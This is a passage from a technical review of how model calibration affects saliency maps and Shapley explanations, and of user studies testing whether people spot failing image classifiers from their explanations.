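The factor in front of ∂z/∂x_i is the same for every pixel of an image. For an image with a logit of 6, raising T from 1 to 3 lowers the fake probability from 0.998 to 0.88 and makes every pixel's gradient about 14 times larger. A heat map rescaled to its own range therefore looks the same as before. An ordinary Grad-CAM map is computed from the logit, so it also looks the same after rescaling, however many classes there are.

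Occlusion maps keep their order. If removing patch i lowers the logit by d_i, the probability drops by σ(z/T) − σ((z − d_i)/T). Since σ is an increasing function, the patch with the larger d_i has the larger drop at every temperature. The spacing between patches can change a good deal, though:

| Temperature | Drop for patch A (logit 6 to 0) | Drop for patch B (logit 6 to 3) | B as a share of A |
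|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.498 | 0.045 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.381 | 0.150 | 39% |

Patch B would be almost invisible in the first heat map and clearly visible in the second. Biswas's faithfulness measure, which uses only ranks, would give both maps the same score.

### Averages over masks and rival classes

Temperature scaling can change how RISE ranks pixels, because RISE averages probabilities over many masks. Suppose two masks show pixel A and hide pixel B, and two others do the reverse.

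| Pixel | Logits under its two masks | Average probability, T = 1 | Average probability, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 and −1 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| B | 1 and 1 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

At T = 1, logits of 4 and 8 both give probabilities close to 1. At T = 4 the probabilities are further apart, and A overtakes B. LIME and Shapley values also combine the outputs for many masked copies, so they can change in the same way when the analyst explains the probability. Integrated gradients of the probability can change too, unless the logit is linear in the features, because the factor (1/T) · p(1 − p) varies along the path from the baseline to the image.

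With more than two classes, even a plain gradient of the probability can change its pattern. For class c,

∂p_c/∂x_i = (p_c/T) · Σ_k p_k · (∂z_c/∂x_i − ∂z_k/∂x_i),

so each rival class k counts in proportion to its own probability. Take a picture labelled "cat", with "lynx" and "sofa" as the rivals and the lynx logit 2 above the sofa logit. One pixel raises the cat logit by 1 relative to lynx, and another raises it by 3 relative to sofa. At T = 1, lynx is 7.4 times as probable as sofa and the first pixel has the larger gradient. At T = 4, lynx is only 1.6 times as probable and the second pixel has the larger gradient.

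The new map is not necessarily better. The network computes the same logits from the same pixels at every temperature, so we need experiments to determine whether recalibration improves an explanation.

### Calibrating image classifiers before explaining them

Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022), in *Calibrate to Interpret*, compared saliency maps before and after recalibration on five pairs of network and dataset. The datasets were CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories), Food-101 (dishes) and a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They recalibrated the networks with temperature scaling and with Dirichlet calibration, which multiplies the logarithms of the class probabilities by a fitted matrix, adds a fitted constant for each class and converts the results back to probabilities.

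| Network and dataset | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Food-101 | 44.7% | 0.200 | 0.030 | 0.063 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 68.1% | 0.200 | 0.044 | 0.048 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 63.7% | 0.148 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| ResNet50, Food-101 | 81.7% | 0.080 | 0.032 | 0.046 |
| EfficientNet-B0, birds | 79.8% | 0.071 | 0.023 | 0.009 |

All five networks have accuracy far above chance, which is about 1% or less with this many classes. The experiment therefore tests networks that do their task well but have poorly calibrated probabilities, and it is weaker evidence about classifiers near chance.

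Scafarto and colleagues made maps for 2,500 images per dataset with four methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, RISE and Meaningful Perturbation. Recalibration changed the maps from all four methods, and it changed those from RISE and Meaningful Perturbation by far the most. In early tests, it had little effect on Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT (a relative of LRP), and Scafarto and colleagues left these methods out of the paper. They give no numbers for those tests, but the formulas predict this result for Grad-CAM with temperature scaling.

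Meaningful Perturbation looks for a small, smooth mask that makes the class probability fall as far as possible. The mask m has a value between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible) for each pixel, and the method minimises

λ·‖1 − m‖₁ + β·TV(m) + p_c(x ⊙ m).

The first term penalises hiding a lot of the image, the second (the total variation) penalises ragged masks, and the third is the probability of class c for the masked image. On an overconfident model, the third term hardly changes at first because p(1 − p) is close to zero, so the optimiser mostly reduces the two penalties.

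To test faithfulness, Scafarto and colleagues ran a deletion test that replaced pixels with blur, and rescaled each class-probability curve to start at 1. Calibrating the model reduced the area under the curve, where lower is better, for RISE and Meaningful Perturbation, but changed it little for the two gradient methods. Meaningful Perturbation had the lowest areas before calibration and also improved the most. Its maps became smoother, with about a tenth of their previous total variation.

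The deletion area is a flawed measure here because it can change when the map doesn't. Suppose a map's first two deletions take the logit of a two-class model from 6 to 3 to 0. The rescaled curve runs 1, 0.95, 0.50 at T = 1 and 1, 0.83, 0.57 at T = 3, so the area falls from 0.85 to 0.81. Scafarto and colleagues checked for this by removing regions in random order for both the calibrated and uncalibrated models, and got similar curves. That is reassuring, although a random order may take the logit through a different range than a good map would.

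Their other measure avoids most of the problem. It is the share of images on which a map has a smaller deletion area than a random order does on the same model. Calibration raised this share for all but one combination of model and method, by amounts ranging from slight to large.

Calibration might merely be retuning Meaningful Perturbation. In the earlier example, raising T from 1 to 3 made the gradient of the probability 14 times larger but left the penalties unchanged. Dividing λ and β by a suitable number might have had much the same effect for the uncalibrated model. Meaningful Perturbation is known to produce artefacts when nobody tunes its settings, and Scafarto and colleagues did not fine-tune the optimiser.

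The best evidence against this objection is a sweep over temperatures with two of the networks on CIFAR-100. The deletion area for Meaningful Perturbation was lowest at the temperature that calibrated the model, and there is no obvious reason why retuning alone would put the minimum there. I would still want the sweep repeated with several values of λ, and both sets of maps scored on the same fixed output, before treating calibration as the cause.

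Calibration also made the maps of Meaningful Perturbation more stable. The researchers added slight noise to each of 150 images 40 times and measured how much the maps changed. Most of the other methods were as stable as before, and RISE remained the least stable, probably because 4,000 random masks were too few.

Scafarto and colleagues argue that a good explanation should reflect the model's uncertainty, and that sensitivity to calibration might therefore serve as a new sanity check. This seems to me the wrong test for heat maps. In a two-class gradient map, temperature changes only the size of the scores. Rescaling the map removes that difference, so the map fails the test even though it locates the influential pixels equally well at any temperature.

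Löfström and colleagues (2023) studied the same question on tabular data in *Investigating the impact of calibration on the quality of explanations*. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, count that work and *Calibrate to Interpret* as the first empirical evidence that ordinary calibration might help explanations. However, they think explanations need a different kind of calibration.

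### Confidence when most of the input is gone

Explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP query the model mainly on altered inputs, while developers calibrate it on intact ones. A model that is well calibrated on whole photographs can be badly calibrated on photographs with half their pixels blacked out.

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) removed most of the words from texts and found that the models' confidence stayed high. This is a problem for any explanation that measures a word's importance by how much confidence drops when the word is removed. If a model is still 99% confident when only one meaningless word is left, the drops are little help in identifying which of the other words mattered.

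To fix this, they trained further with a reward for high entropy on the shortened texts. For two classes, the entropy −Σ p ln p is 0.056 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and reaches its maximum of 0.693 when both are 0.5.

High entropy and good calibration are different targets. If the only word left of a film review is "dreadful", the review is probably negative, and a calibrated model should give "negative" a high probability. Training that pushed the predicted probability for every shortened text towards 0.5 would train the model not to use the remaining evidence. Further training also produces a new model to explain, whereas recalibration keeps the original network and changes only how its logits become probabilities.

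### A temperature for each amount of masking

ReCalX, the method that Decker and colleagues propose, fits a separate temperature for each level of damage. The level is the share of features that a mask hides, so a mask that hides 35 of an image's 50 segments has level 0.7. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins, usually ten.
2. For each bin, take labelled validation examples and hide random sets of features with a level in that bin.
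3. Choose the temperature that minimises the cross-entropy on these masked copies, using the labels of the originals.
4. When LIME or SHAP queries the model on a masked input, divide the logits by the temperature for that bin.

The experiments used 200 validation examples with ten masked copies each, or 2,000 inputs per bin. The researchers measured calibration error on at least 5,000 new examples, using the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ q ln(q/p), between the observed class frequencies q and the predicted probabilities p, rather than ECE. It is zero for a calibrated model and grows quickly when a model is confidently wrong.

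The table gives the error at the worst level of masking for four ImageNet classifiers. ViT is a vision transformer, and SigLIP matches images to written class names.

| Model | Replacement | No calibration | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Zeros | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | Zeros | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | Zeros | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
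| SigLIP | Zeros | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |
| ResNet50 | Blur | 0.416 | 0.166 | 0.014 |
| DenseNet121 | Blur | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| ViT | Blur | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| SigLIP | Blur | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.010 |

Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on intact images, worsened the vision transformer's calibration under both replacements. This is probably because the transformer was slightly underconfident on intact images. The fitted temperature would then be below 1, which would raise confidence on masked images, where it was already too high. The problem was more common on tabular data, where ordinary scaling raised the worst error in seven of eight combinations of network and dataset. ReCalX lowered it in all eight, though in one case only from 0.083 to 0.077.

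No single temperature could have done as well, because the error varies with the amount of masking, and the pattern differs between models. The error usually grows with more masking, but for ResNet50 with zeros it was largest at the lower levels.

The type of replacement also matters. DenseNet121's worst error was five times as high with zeros as with blur. This supports the suspicion that deletion tests partly measure the damage deletion does to the image, and suggests that choosing a better replacement might help more than any calibrator.

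### Credit for features the model ignores

Decker and colleagues want the recalibrated explanation to stay true to the original model, so they require that, for any fixed set of visible features, recalibration not change how much information the output carries about the class. Temperature scaling meets this condition.

But a Shapley value compares outputs for different sets of visible features, and ReCalX may use a different temperature for each set. Suppose a two-class model uses only the first of two features, and its logit is 4 when that feature is visible and 0 when it is hidden. Suppose also that ReCalX has fitted temperatures of 1 for intact inputs, 2 with one feature hidden and 4 with both hidden.

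| Visible features | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability with ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| First only | 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At T = 1, the Shapley values are 0.48 for the feature the model uses and 0 for the one it ignores. With ReCalX they are 0.43 and 0.05, so the ignored feature gets about a tenth of the credit. Hiding that feature does not change the logit, but it moves the input into a bin where the model has been less reliable on average.

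This is arguably sensible, because the recalibrated probabilities describe how reliable the model is at each level of masking. The original logits are still the better choice for finding out which pixels a detector responds to.

### Splitting the value of a feature into three parts

Decker and colleagues also offer a theory of why calibration should matter. It concerns explanations of a model's performance over a whole dataset, where the value of a set of features S is the reduction in cross-entropy from seeing them:

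v(S) = (average loss with everything hidden) − (average loss with only S visible).

The expected cross-entropy of any classifier equals H(Y) − I + CE, where H(Y) is the entropy of the classes, I is the mutual information between the model's output and the class, and CE is the KL calibration error. When every feature is hidden and replaced with fixed values, the output is the same for every input, so I is zero and CE is the divergence of that constant output from the base rate. Subtracting one loss from the other gives their theorem:

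v(S) = (bias of the baseline) + (information in the output) − (calibration error).

For a worked case, take a balanced two-class task and a feature that points to the right class 80% of the time. The information in it is ln 2 − 0.500 = 0.193 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). If the model assigns a probability of 0.99 whenever it sees this feature, the calibration error is

0.8·ln(0.8/0.99) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.01) = 0.429.

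| Output with everything hidden | Feature | Baseline bias | Information | Calibration error | Value v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Right 80% of the time, stated at 99% | 0 | 0.193 | 0.429 | −0.236 |
| 0.50 | Right 80% of the time, stated at 80% | 0 | 0.193 | 0 | +0.193 |
| 0.95 | Right 80% of the time, stated at 99% | 0.830 | 0.193 | 0.429 | +0.594 |
| 0.95 | No information, output returns to 0.50 | 0.830 | 0 | 0 | +0.830 |

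In the first row, a useful feature appears harmful because the rare confident errors outweigh the gains from correct answers. In the second row, recalibration restores the feature's true value.

I added the last two rows, which matter more for a classifier that favours one class. If the model gives a blank input a 0.95 probability of being fake, any feature that moves the output back to 0.5 gets credit for undoing the bias. A feature with no information about the class then has a value of 0.830, more than the 0.693 that a perfect feature could have with a baseline of 0.5.

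ReCalX can remove the bias in this example by fitting a very large temperature for fully masked inputs, which brings their output to 0.5. This works only because the classes are balanced. If one image in ten is fake, the output for a fully masked input should be 0.10, but no positive temperature can move a probability of 0.95 below 0.5. Even the best temperature leaves a baseline bias of 0.368. Correcting a class bias requires an added constant, such as the prior correction or the constant terms in Dirichlet calibration.

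The theorem is about average performance measured with labels. A Shapley explanation of one photograph uses no labels, so it doesn't follow that recalibration will improve that explanation by the same amount, or at all.

### Retraining, stability and human judgement

Decker and colleagues first tested the explanations themselves by removing features and retraining. For tabular data, they ranked the features by their average Shapley values over 1,000 examples, deleted the highest-ranked ones, and trained new networks on the rest with three random seeds. A larger rise in loss means the deleted features were harder to replace. On an electricity dataset, deleting the top three features increased the loss by 33% with the ReCalX ranking and by 24% with the original ranking. Wherever the two rankings differed, the ReCalX ranking led to the greater loss.

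Decker and colleagues read this as better identification of the features that the model relies on. Retraining can't establish that, because the loss is measured on new models that never saw the deleted features. Suppose a model relies entirely on one of two identical columns. A faithful explanation would rank that column first, but a model retrained without it would perform just as well using the other. The test does show that ReCalX rankings are a better guide to which features contain information about the outcome, as expected from the theorem.

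The second test measured sensitivity, the amount by which an explanation changes when the input changes very slightly. It covered the four ImageNet classifiers, three explanation methods and both replacements, with 200 images each. A few of the results with zeros as the replacement:

| Model and method | Average sensitivity, original | Average sensitivity, ReCalX |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, Kernel SHAP | 1.465 | 1.125 |
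| ViT, LIME | 1.498 | 1.155 |
| SigLIP, feature ablation | 1.140 | 0.922 |
| ResNet50, Kernel SHAP | 1.434 | 1.364 |

Kernel SHAP is one version of SHAP, and feature ablation removes one region at a time. ReCalX lowered average sensitivity in all 24 combinations, by 3% to 23%. If the measure does not divide by the size of the explanation, part of this drop could come simply from smaller scores.

*Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), an earlier workshop paper about ReCalX, compared the maps with the parts of ImageNet photographs that annotators had marked as important. For Shapley values on a DenseNet, the rank correlation with those marks rose from 0.164 to 0.240. The share of positive scores inside a box drawn around the object rose from 36.2% to 38.2%. All the other combinations also improved, but LIME's gains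 were smaller, at most 0.017 in correlation and 0.9 percentage points in the share inside the box.

These gains are in plausibility, or how closely the maps agree with human annotators. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, its map should differ from the annotators' marks, and a calibrator that improved the agreement would hide the fault. On ImageNet, where the classifiers are good and usually respond to the object, closer agreement is mild evidence of better maps, but it would be very weak evidence for a detector near chance.

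### The bound for a single explanation

Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together. Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2022), in *Local calibration*, note that it is in general impossible to measure the reliability of an individual prediction. Decker and colleagues nevertheless give a bound for individual explanations. Let φ be the explanation of an input with d features, φ* the explanation that the model would have if it were perfectly calibrated under every mask, and CE_max the largest calibration error over all masks. As printed, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

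(1/d)·‖φ − φ*‖² ≤ 2·CE_max + √(8·log(1/δ)).

At δ = 0.05, the second term is √(8 × 3.00) ≈ 4.9. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so two of them differ by at most 2, and the mean squared difference on the left cannot exceed 4. The bound therefore holds for any two explanations, however different, and gives no guarantee at the usual 95% level.

If the calibration error is zero, φ and φ* are the same and the left side is zero, but the right side is still 4.9. It drops below 4 only when δ is above e^(−2), or 0.135, which means accepting less than 87% confidence. The theorem as printed therefore gives no practical support to the claim that calibration improves single explanations.

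A more useful statement is available for Shapley values. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, implies that the squared gap between a stated and a calibrated class probability is at most half the KL divergence. Each Shapley value is an average of differences between two outputs, and the square of such a difference is at most twice the sum of the two squared gaps. Averaging over inputs then gives

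E[(1/d)·‖φ − φ*‖²] ≤ 2·CE_max.

This bound omits the term that made the printed bound useless, but it holds only on average over inputs. For individual inputs, Markov's inequality multiplies the bound by 1/δ and allows a fraction δ of inputs to exceed it. With δ = 0.05, at most 5% of inputs have a mean squared difference above 40·CE_max.

For the vision transformer with zeros, inserting the worst errors from the table gives an average of at most 0.52 before recalibration and 0.016 after it. Before recalibration, the typical gap per feature could therefore be as large as √0.52, or about 0.72, so the bound is too loose to be useful. After recalibration, the typical gap is at most √0.016, or about 0.12, and the 95% limit for a single image is 0.31.

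These numbers are optimistic, because the table gives the worst average error for a level of masking, while CE_max is the worst error for any single mask. Masks that cover the object share a temperature with masks that cover an equal amount of background, and the model may be much worse calibrated on one than on the other. The bound also measures the distance to φ*, the explanation of a calibrated version of the same model, so if that model relies on file compression, φ* reflects that reliance.

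### A calibrated model with nothing to explain

A classifier that gives every image the base rate as its fake probability, such as 0.30 when 30% of the images are fake, is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish fake images from real ones. Every attribution score is zero, as with the rule that always answers "fake". The baseline bias, information and calibration error in the decomposition are also zero. The blank map is the correct explanation, and no calibrator can improve on it.

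Sun, Song and Hero argue that a theory of recalibration has to combine calibration with sharpness, because sharpness is essential for predictive power. Sharpness is how far a model's probabilities spread from the base rate. The model that always predicts 0.30 has none, and near-chance detectors like those Biswas recalibrated have very little.

Calibration can make a weak detector's explanations better reflect its low accuracy. For example, a detector might output only 0.99 or 0.01 on a balanced set, be right 55% of the time, and have a baseline output of 0.5. The Shapley values for an image it labels "fake" sum to 0.49, as they would for an excellent detector. Calibrating it requires a temperature of about 23, which lowers the 0.99 output to 0.55 and the sum to 0.05. Readers will see this difference in heat maps only if all the maps share a colour scale.

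The amount of labelled data limits how well this works. If a detector is guessing, the correct temperature is infinite and every score should be zero. But on 200 validation images it could get 57% right by luck, and the fitted temperature would then leave scores that sum to 0.07.

Temperature scaling also cannot correct a detector that ranks genuine images above fakes, because it cannot reverse the order of the scores. The best fit is again an infinite temperature, which gives every image an output of 0.5 and a blank map. The detector's logits would still respond to particular pixels, so an engineer trying to find out why the ranking is inverted would need a map of the logits.

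## How people judge explanations from failing models

An explanation may contain signs that the model is failing, such as a bright region over something irrelevant. Several experiments have tested whether readers notice such signs and act on them.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. In a web survey, the clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it. They judged two cases alone and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians (226) also saw heat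 maps.

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age but not of pneumonia.

The clinicians' accuracy without a model was 73.0% (95% interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table gives the change from that baseline.

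| Model | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard, with heat maps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased, with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Each clinician made three judgements per case, and nine in total with a biased model, so a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake in nine. The heat maps reduced the loss by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may therefore have reversed more than half of the loss or added to it, but they clearly did not reverse all of it.

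MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that most of the loss in accuracy was in specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. Jabbour told MDedge that her team had chosen explanations they considered obvious, which showed the model focusing entirely on irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

The test gave heat maps an advantage, because the cause of the bias was visible in the picture. If the bias had come from a constant in the model's logit, clinicians would have had even less to notice. Even with an obvious map, the reader has to recognise the highlighted area as bone, realise that the model is responding to age, and then give its prediction less weight, and the accuracy figures don't show which of these steps failed.

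### Deciding whether to sell a dog classifier

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to assess the model itself. The participants came from a university mailing list, and over 80% had some experience of machine learning. They played quality testers at a company selling a classifier for ten dog breeds. They saw photographs with the predicted breeds and attribution maps, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the classifier was ready for customers.

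There were five conditions:

- a normal network
- a network with a randomised last layer
- a network trained on random labels
- a network trained on pictures in which each breed had its own background, such as a motorway for pugs
- the normal network applied to breeds it had never learned

Participants firmly rejected the networks with random weights or labels, and the one applied to unfamiliar breeds. They mostly said this was because the predicted breeds were wrong, and they rarely mentioned the maps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people identify defective models mainly by their predictions.

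The network trained on special backgrounds is a better test of the maps. The researchers showed it dogs on the same backgrounds as in training, so it presumably got most breeds right. These are the mean ratings:

| Map | Normal network | Network trained on special backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Participants rated the defective network much lower than the normal one when they saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps, so the conclusion that people ignore attributions seems too sweeping. With integrated gradients, they rated the defective network slightly higher. The differences between integrated gradients and the other two methods were significant for both networks, although the paper gives no intervals for the ratings.

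All participants saw maps, so it is unclear how much the maps contributed. A pug on a motorway looks odd without one.

Most people can see that a pug is not a Great Pyrenees, but they need a detector for fake photographs because they can't check a "fake" label by looking. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that their participants might have behaved differently on a task they knew nothing about.

### Convincing explanations of wrong predictions

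In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) left out the labels so that people could not check them. They ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each, mainly on bird species that few people could identify. They tested Grad-CAM and three models with built-in explanations. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches and shows it as a heat map, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to patches from training pictures.

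In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought it was correct.

| Explanation and images | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 1.08 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 1.31 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 1.37 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 1.05 |
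| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 1.28 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.02 |

The reported standard deviations imply 95% intervals of about ±6 to ±10 points for these percentages. The ratio measures how much a participant's belief should change the odds that a prediction is correct. For Grad-CAM on birds, that belief would raise a probability of 50% to only 52%.

Kim and colleagues attribute these results to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. But no group judged predictions without explanations, so participants may have tended to say yes even without them. Either way, the low ratios mean that participants could hardly tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

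In the second task, participants saw maps for four possible classes and tried to choose the correct one, which they would do 25% of the time by guessing. For Grad-CAM on birds, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong (the intervals are about ±9 and ±6 points). They also had to identify the class the network had chosen. When the network was wrong, they did so 53.6% of the time (±8 points). In those cases, the maps helped participants identify the network's choice but not the correct class.

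Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses, or 10.9% for high-risk ones.

### Estimating accuracy from maps

If people could estimate a classifier's accuracy from its saliency maps, they would know when to ignore the classifier. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* with 166 graduates in information and communication technology. The classifier was a standard ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. For each of 12 classes, participants looked at three images with maps and estimated what percentage of that class's images the network would classify correctly. They then predicted which of six more images it would get right. Each participant saw maps from only one method.

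| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation, compared with Grad-CAM | LIME, compared with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy, percentage points | 18.1 (16.6 to 19.6) | +2.2 (0.2 to 4.2) | +3.2 (1.3 to 5.1) |
| Wrong answers about single images | 37% (36% to 39%) | +2 points (−1 to 5) | +3 points (1 to 6) |

Grad-CAM did best, although trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. Every group had maps, so the results don't show whether any of the maps helped. If the 12 true accuracies were evenly spaced from 45% to 100%, someone who always answered 72.5% would be off by 15 points on average. If the network got 75% of the single images right, someone who always answered "right" would be wrong 25% of the time, less often than any of the groups.

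Kares and colleagues also calculated seven mathematical metrics for the maps. Guided backpropagation came first on four of them, including the deletion test, with an area of 0.069 compared with 0.127 for Grad-CAM. Its users nevertheless judged the classifier's accuracy less well than Grad-CAM's users did. (It is also the method that gave nearly the same map for trained and random networks on ordinary photographs.)

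The researchers then tested whether people made better estimates for classes whose maps scored well. Twelve of the 21 combinations of metric and method gave a significant result, five in the expected direction and seven in the opposite one.

These tests overstate the evidence. Each metric had only 12 values per method, one for each class, and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes. If a class's true accuracy was close to what most people guess, participants' errors would be small whatever the maps for that class looked like. The results are a poor basis for replacing user studies with metrics, but they also don't show that maps with better metric scores are worse for people. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between participants' confidence in a prediction and three measures of how well Grad-CAM located the object.

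### Anticipating a model's mistakes

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) did include people who saw no maps. The 64 participants, who had technical backgrounds, predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction they studied 12 similar examples with known outcomes. Half of the participants saw LRP maps for these examples and half did not, and half of each group saw the network's scores.

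People with maps were right 60.7% of the time, versus 55.1% without them (p = 0.045). That p-value implies an interval for the difference of roughly 0 to 11 points. Showing the scores had no significant effect.

The paper gives results by type of outcome for all participants combined and, apparently, for the people with maps. Because the groups were the same size, readers can calculate the results for the people without maps.

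| What the network did | Photographs | Predicted correctly without maps | Predicted correctly with maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected the animal | 6 | 79% | 80% |
| Reported an animal that was absent | 4 | 45% | 49% |
| Missed the animal | 4 | 30% | 44% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from animals the network missed. One possible reason is that maps of missed animals usually highlight very little, which could teach people that the network needs more evidence than they do. If so, the benefit would disappear when software rescales each map to its own range.

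This result is encouraging, but it depends on four photographs, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their study design can't support conclusions about separate types of outcome. Even with maps, people did no better than chance on the photographs the network got wrong. Overall, they expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on only 42.9% of the photographs.

Maps made people worse at a related task in Shen and Huang (2020), *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* Crowd workers saw a photograph and its correct label, learned that a classifier had mislabelled it, and tried to pick the classifier's wrong answer from five options. The better controlled of the two experiments used 200 images and separate groups of workers. In it, workers answered correctly 73% of the time without maps and 63% with them (p < 0.01). In the other experiment,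 accuracy fell from 81% to 73% with maps.

The drop was largest, at 18 points, when the network had confused similar-looking objects or relied on the surroundings. But the four other options were random ImageNet labels, so workers could do well by choosing whatever looked most like the object. Seeing five maps side by side may have distracted them from this strategy.

Existing maps may not be good enough. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, addressed this possibility with "oracle" maps, which highlighted images according to simple rules that revealed the answer. Participants with machine-learning experience chose which of two networks was more likely to classify an image correctly. One network detected buses and trains, while the other had learned from mislabelled pictures of cars, vans and lorries. In a second task, participants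 predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a network's answer.

| Maps shown in training and testing | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% ± 9.7 | 56.9% ± 11.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 48.9% ± 10.4 | 63.3% ± 11.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.7% ± 9.8 | 58.3% ± 11.5 |
| Oracle | 75.6% ± 8.9 | 68.1% ± 10.8 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, no group's choices differed significantly from those of the group without maps. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Its percentages and intervals match groups of only six or seven people, with every answer counted as independent. People still seem to have learned something from the oracle maps, since 41.7% of those who saw them mentioned false alarms on cars or other vehicles, compared with 16.7% of those without maps.

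### Agreement is not the same as judgement

An explanation can raise people's accuracy merely by making them follow the model more often. Suppose a fraction a of a model's advice on a two-way decision is correct, and that people accept a fraction r_c of correct advice and r_w of wrong advice. Their accuracy is

a·r_c + (1 − a)(1 − r_w).

If an explanation raises both r_c and r_w by d, accuracy changes by d(2a − 1). For d = 10 percentage points:

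| Share of advice that is correct | Change in people's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | +10 points |
| 90% | +8 points |
| 50% | 0 |
| 30% | −4 points |

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the diagnostic advice in that study was correct, so simply following the advice more often would have produced the same benefit. A study can show that explanations help people reject wrong outputs only if it includes wrong outputs and r_w falls.

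By this standard, the heat maps in the study by Jabbour and colleagues did no harm and little good. Adding them raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points with the biased model and 1.5 points with the standard model, differences small enough to be due to chance. If the heat maps had made clinicians more likely to follow the model, accuracy with the biased model should have been lower with them than without them.

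Other studies of doctors also found that explanations added little to the benefit of the prediction itself. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The last increase was not significant, and it could have come from looking at the scan again, because the maps were always shown last.

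In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs for simulated cases. Advice from a model changed their prescriptions, but explaining the advice with a simple list of important features did not increase its influence. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness were unrelated to whether the explanations changed their prescriptions, so questionnaires are a poor substitute for measuring decisions.

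### Expertise, feedback and confidence

The clearest success among these experiments is the wolf-and-husky study by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which explanations made students trust a bad classifier less. The students' training in machine learning may have helped them see why snow mattered. But Im and colleagues' participants also had machine learning experience, and Jabbour and colleagues tested people with extensive medical knowledge, so neither kind of expertise seems to be enough on its own.

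The question people had to answer may matter more. The students judged the classifier after looking at ten predictions, whereas the clinicians had to diagnose one patient at a time. The students could see a pattern when snow recurred across several pictures, but a single highlighted bone could be a quirk of one map. In the dog experiment, people also judged the model as a whole, and two of the three kinds of map seem to have helped them.

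None of the studies compared people who received feedback after each answer with people who did not. When a model is near chance, feedback could be more useful than a map. Someone who learns that a detector was wrong on 10 of the last 20 images has good reason to ignore it, and doesn't need to know which pixels it used.

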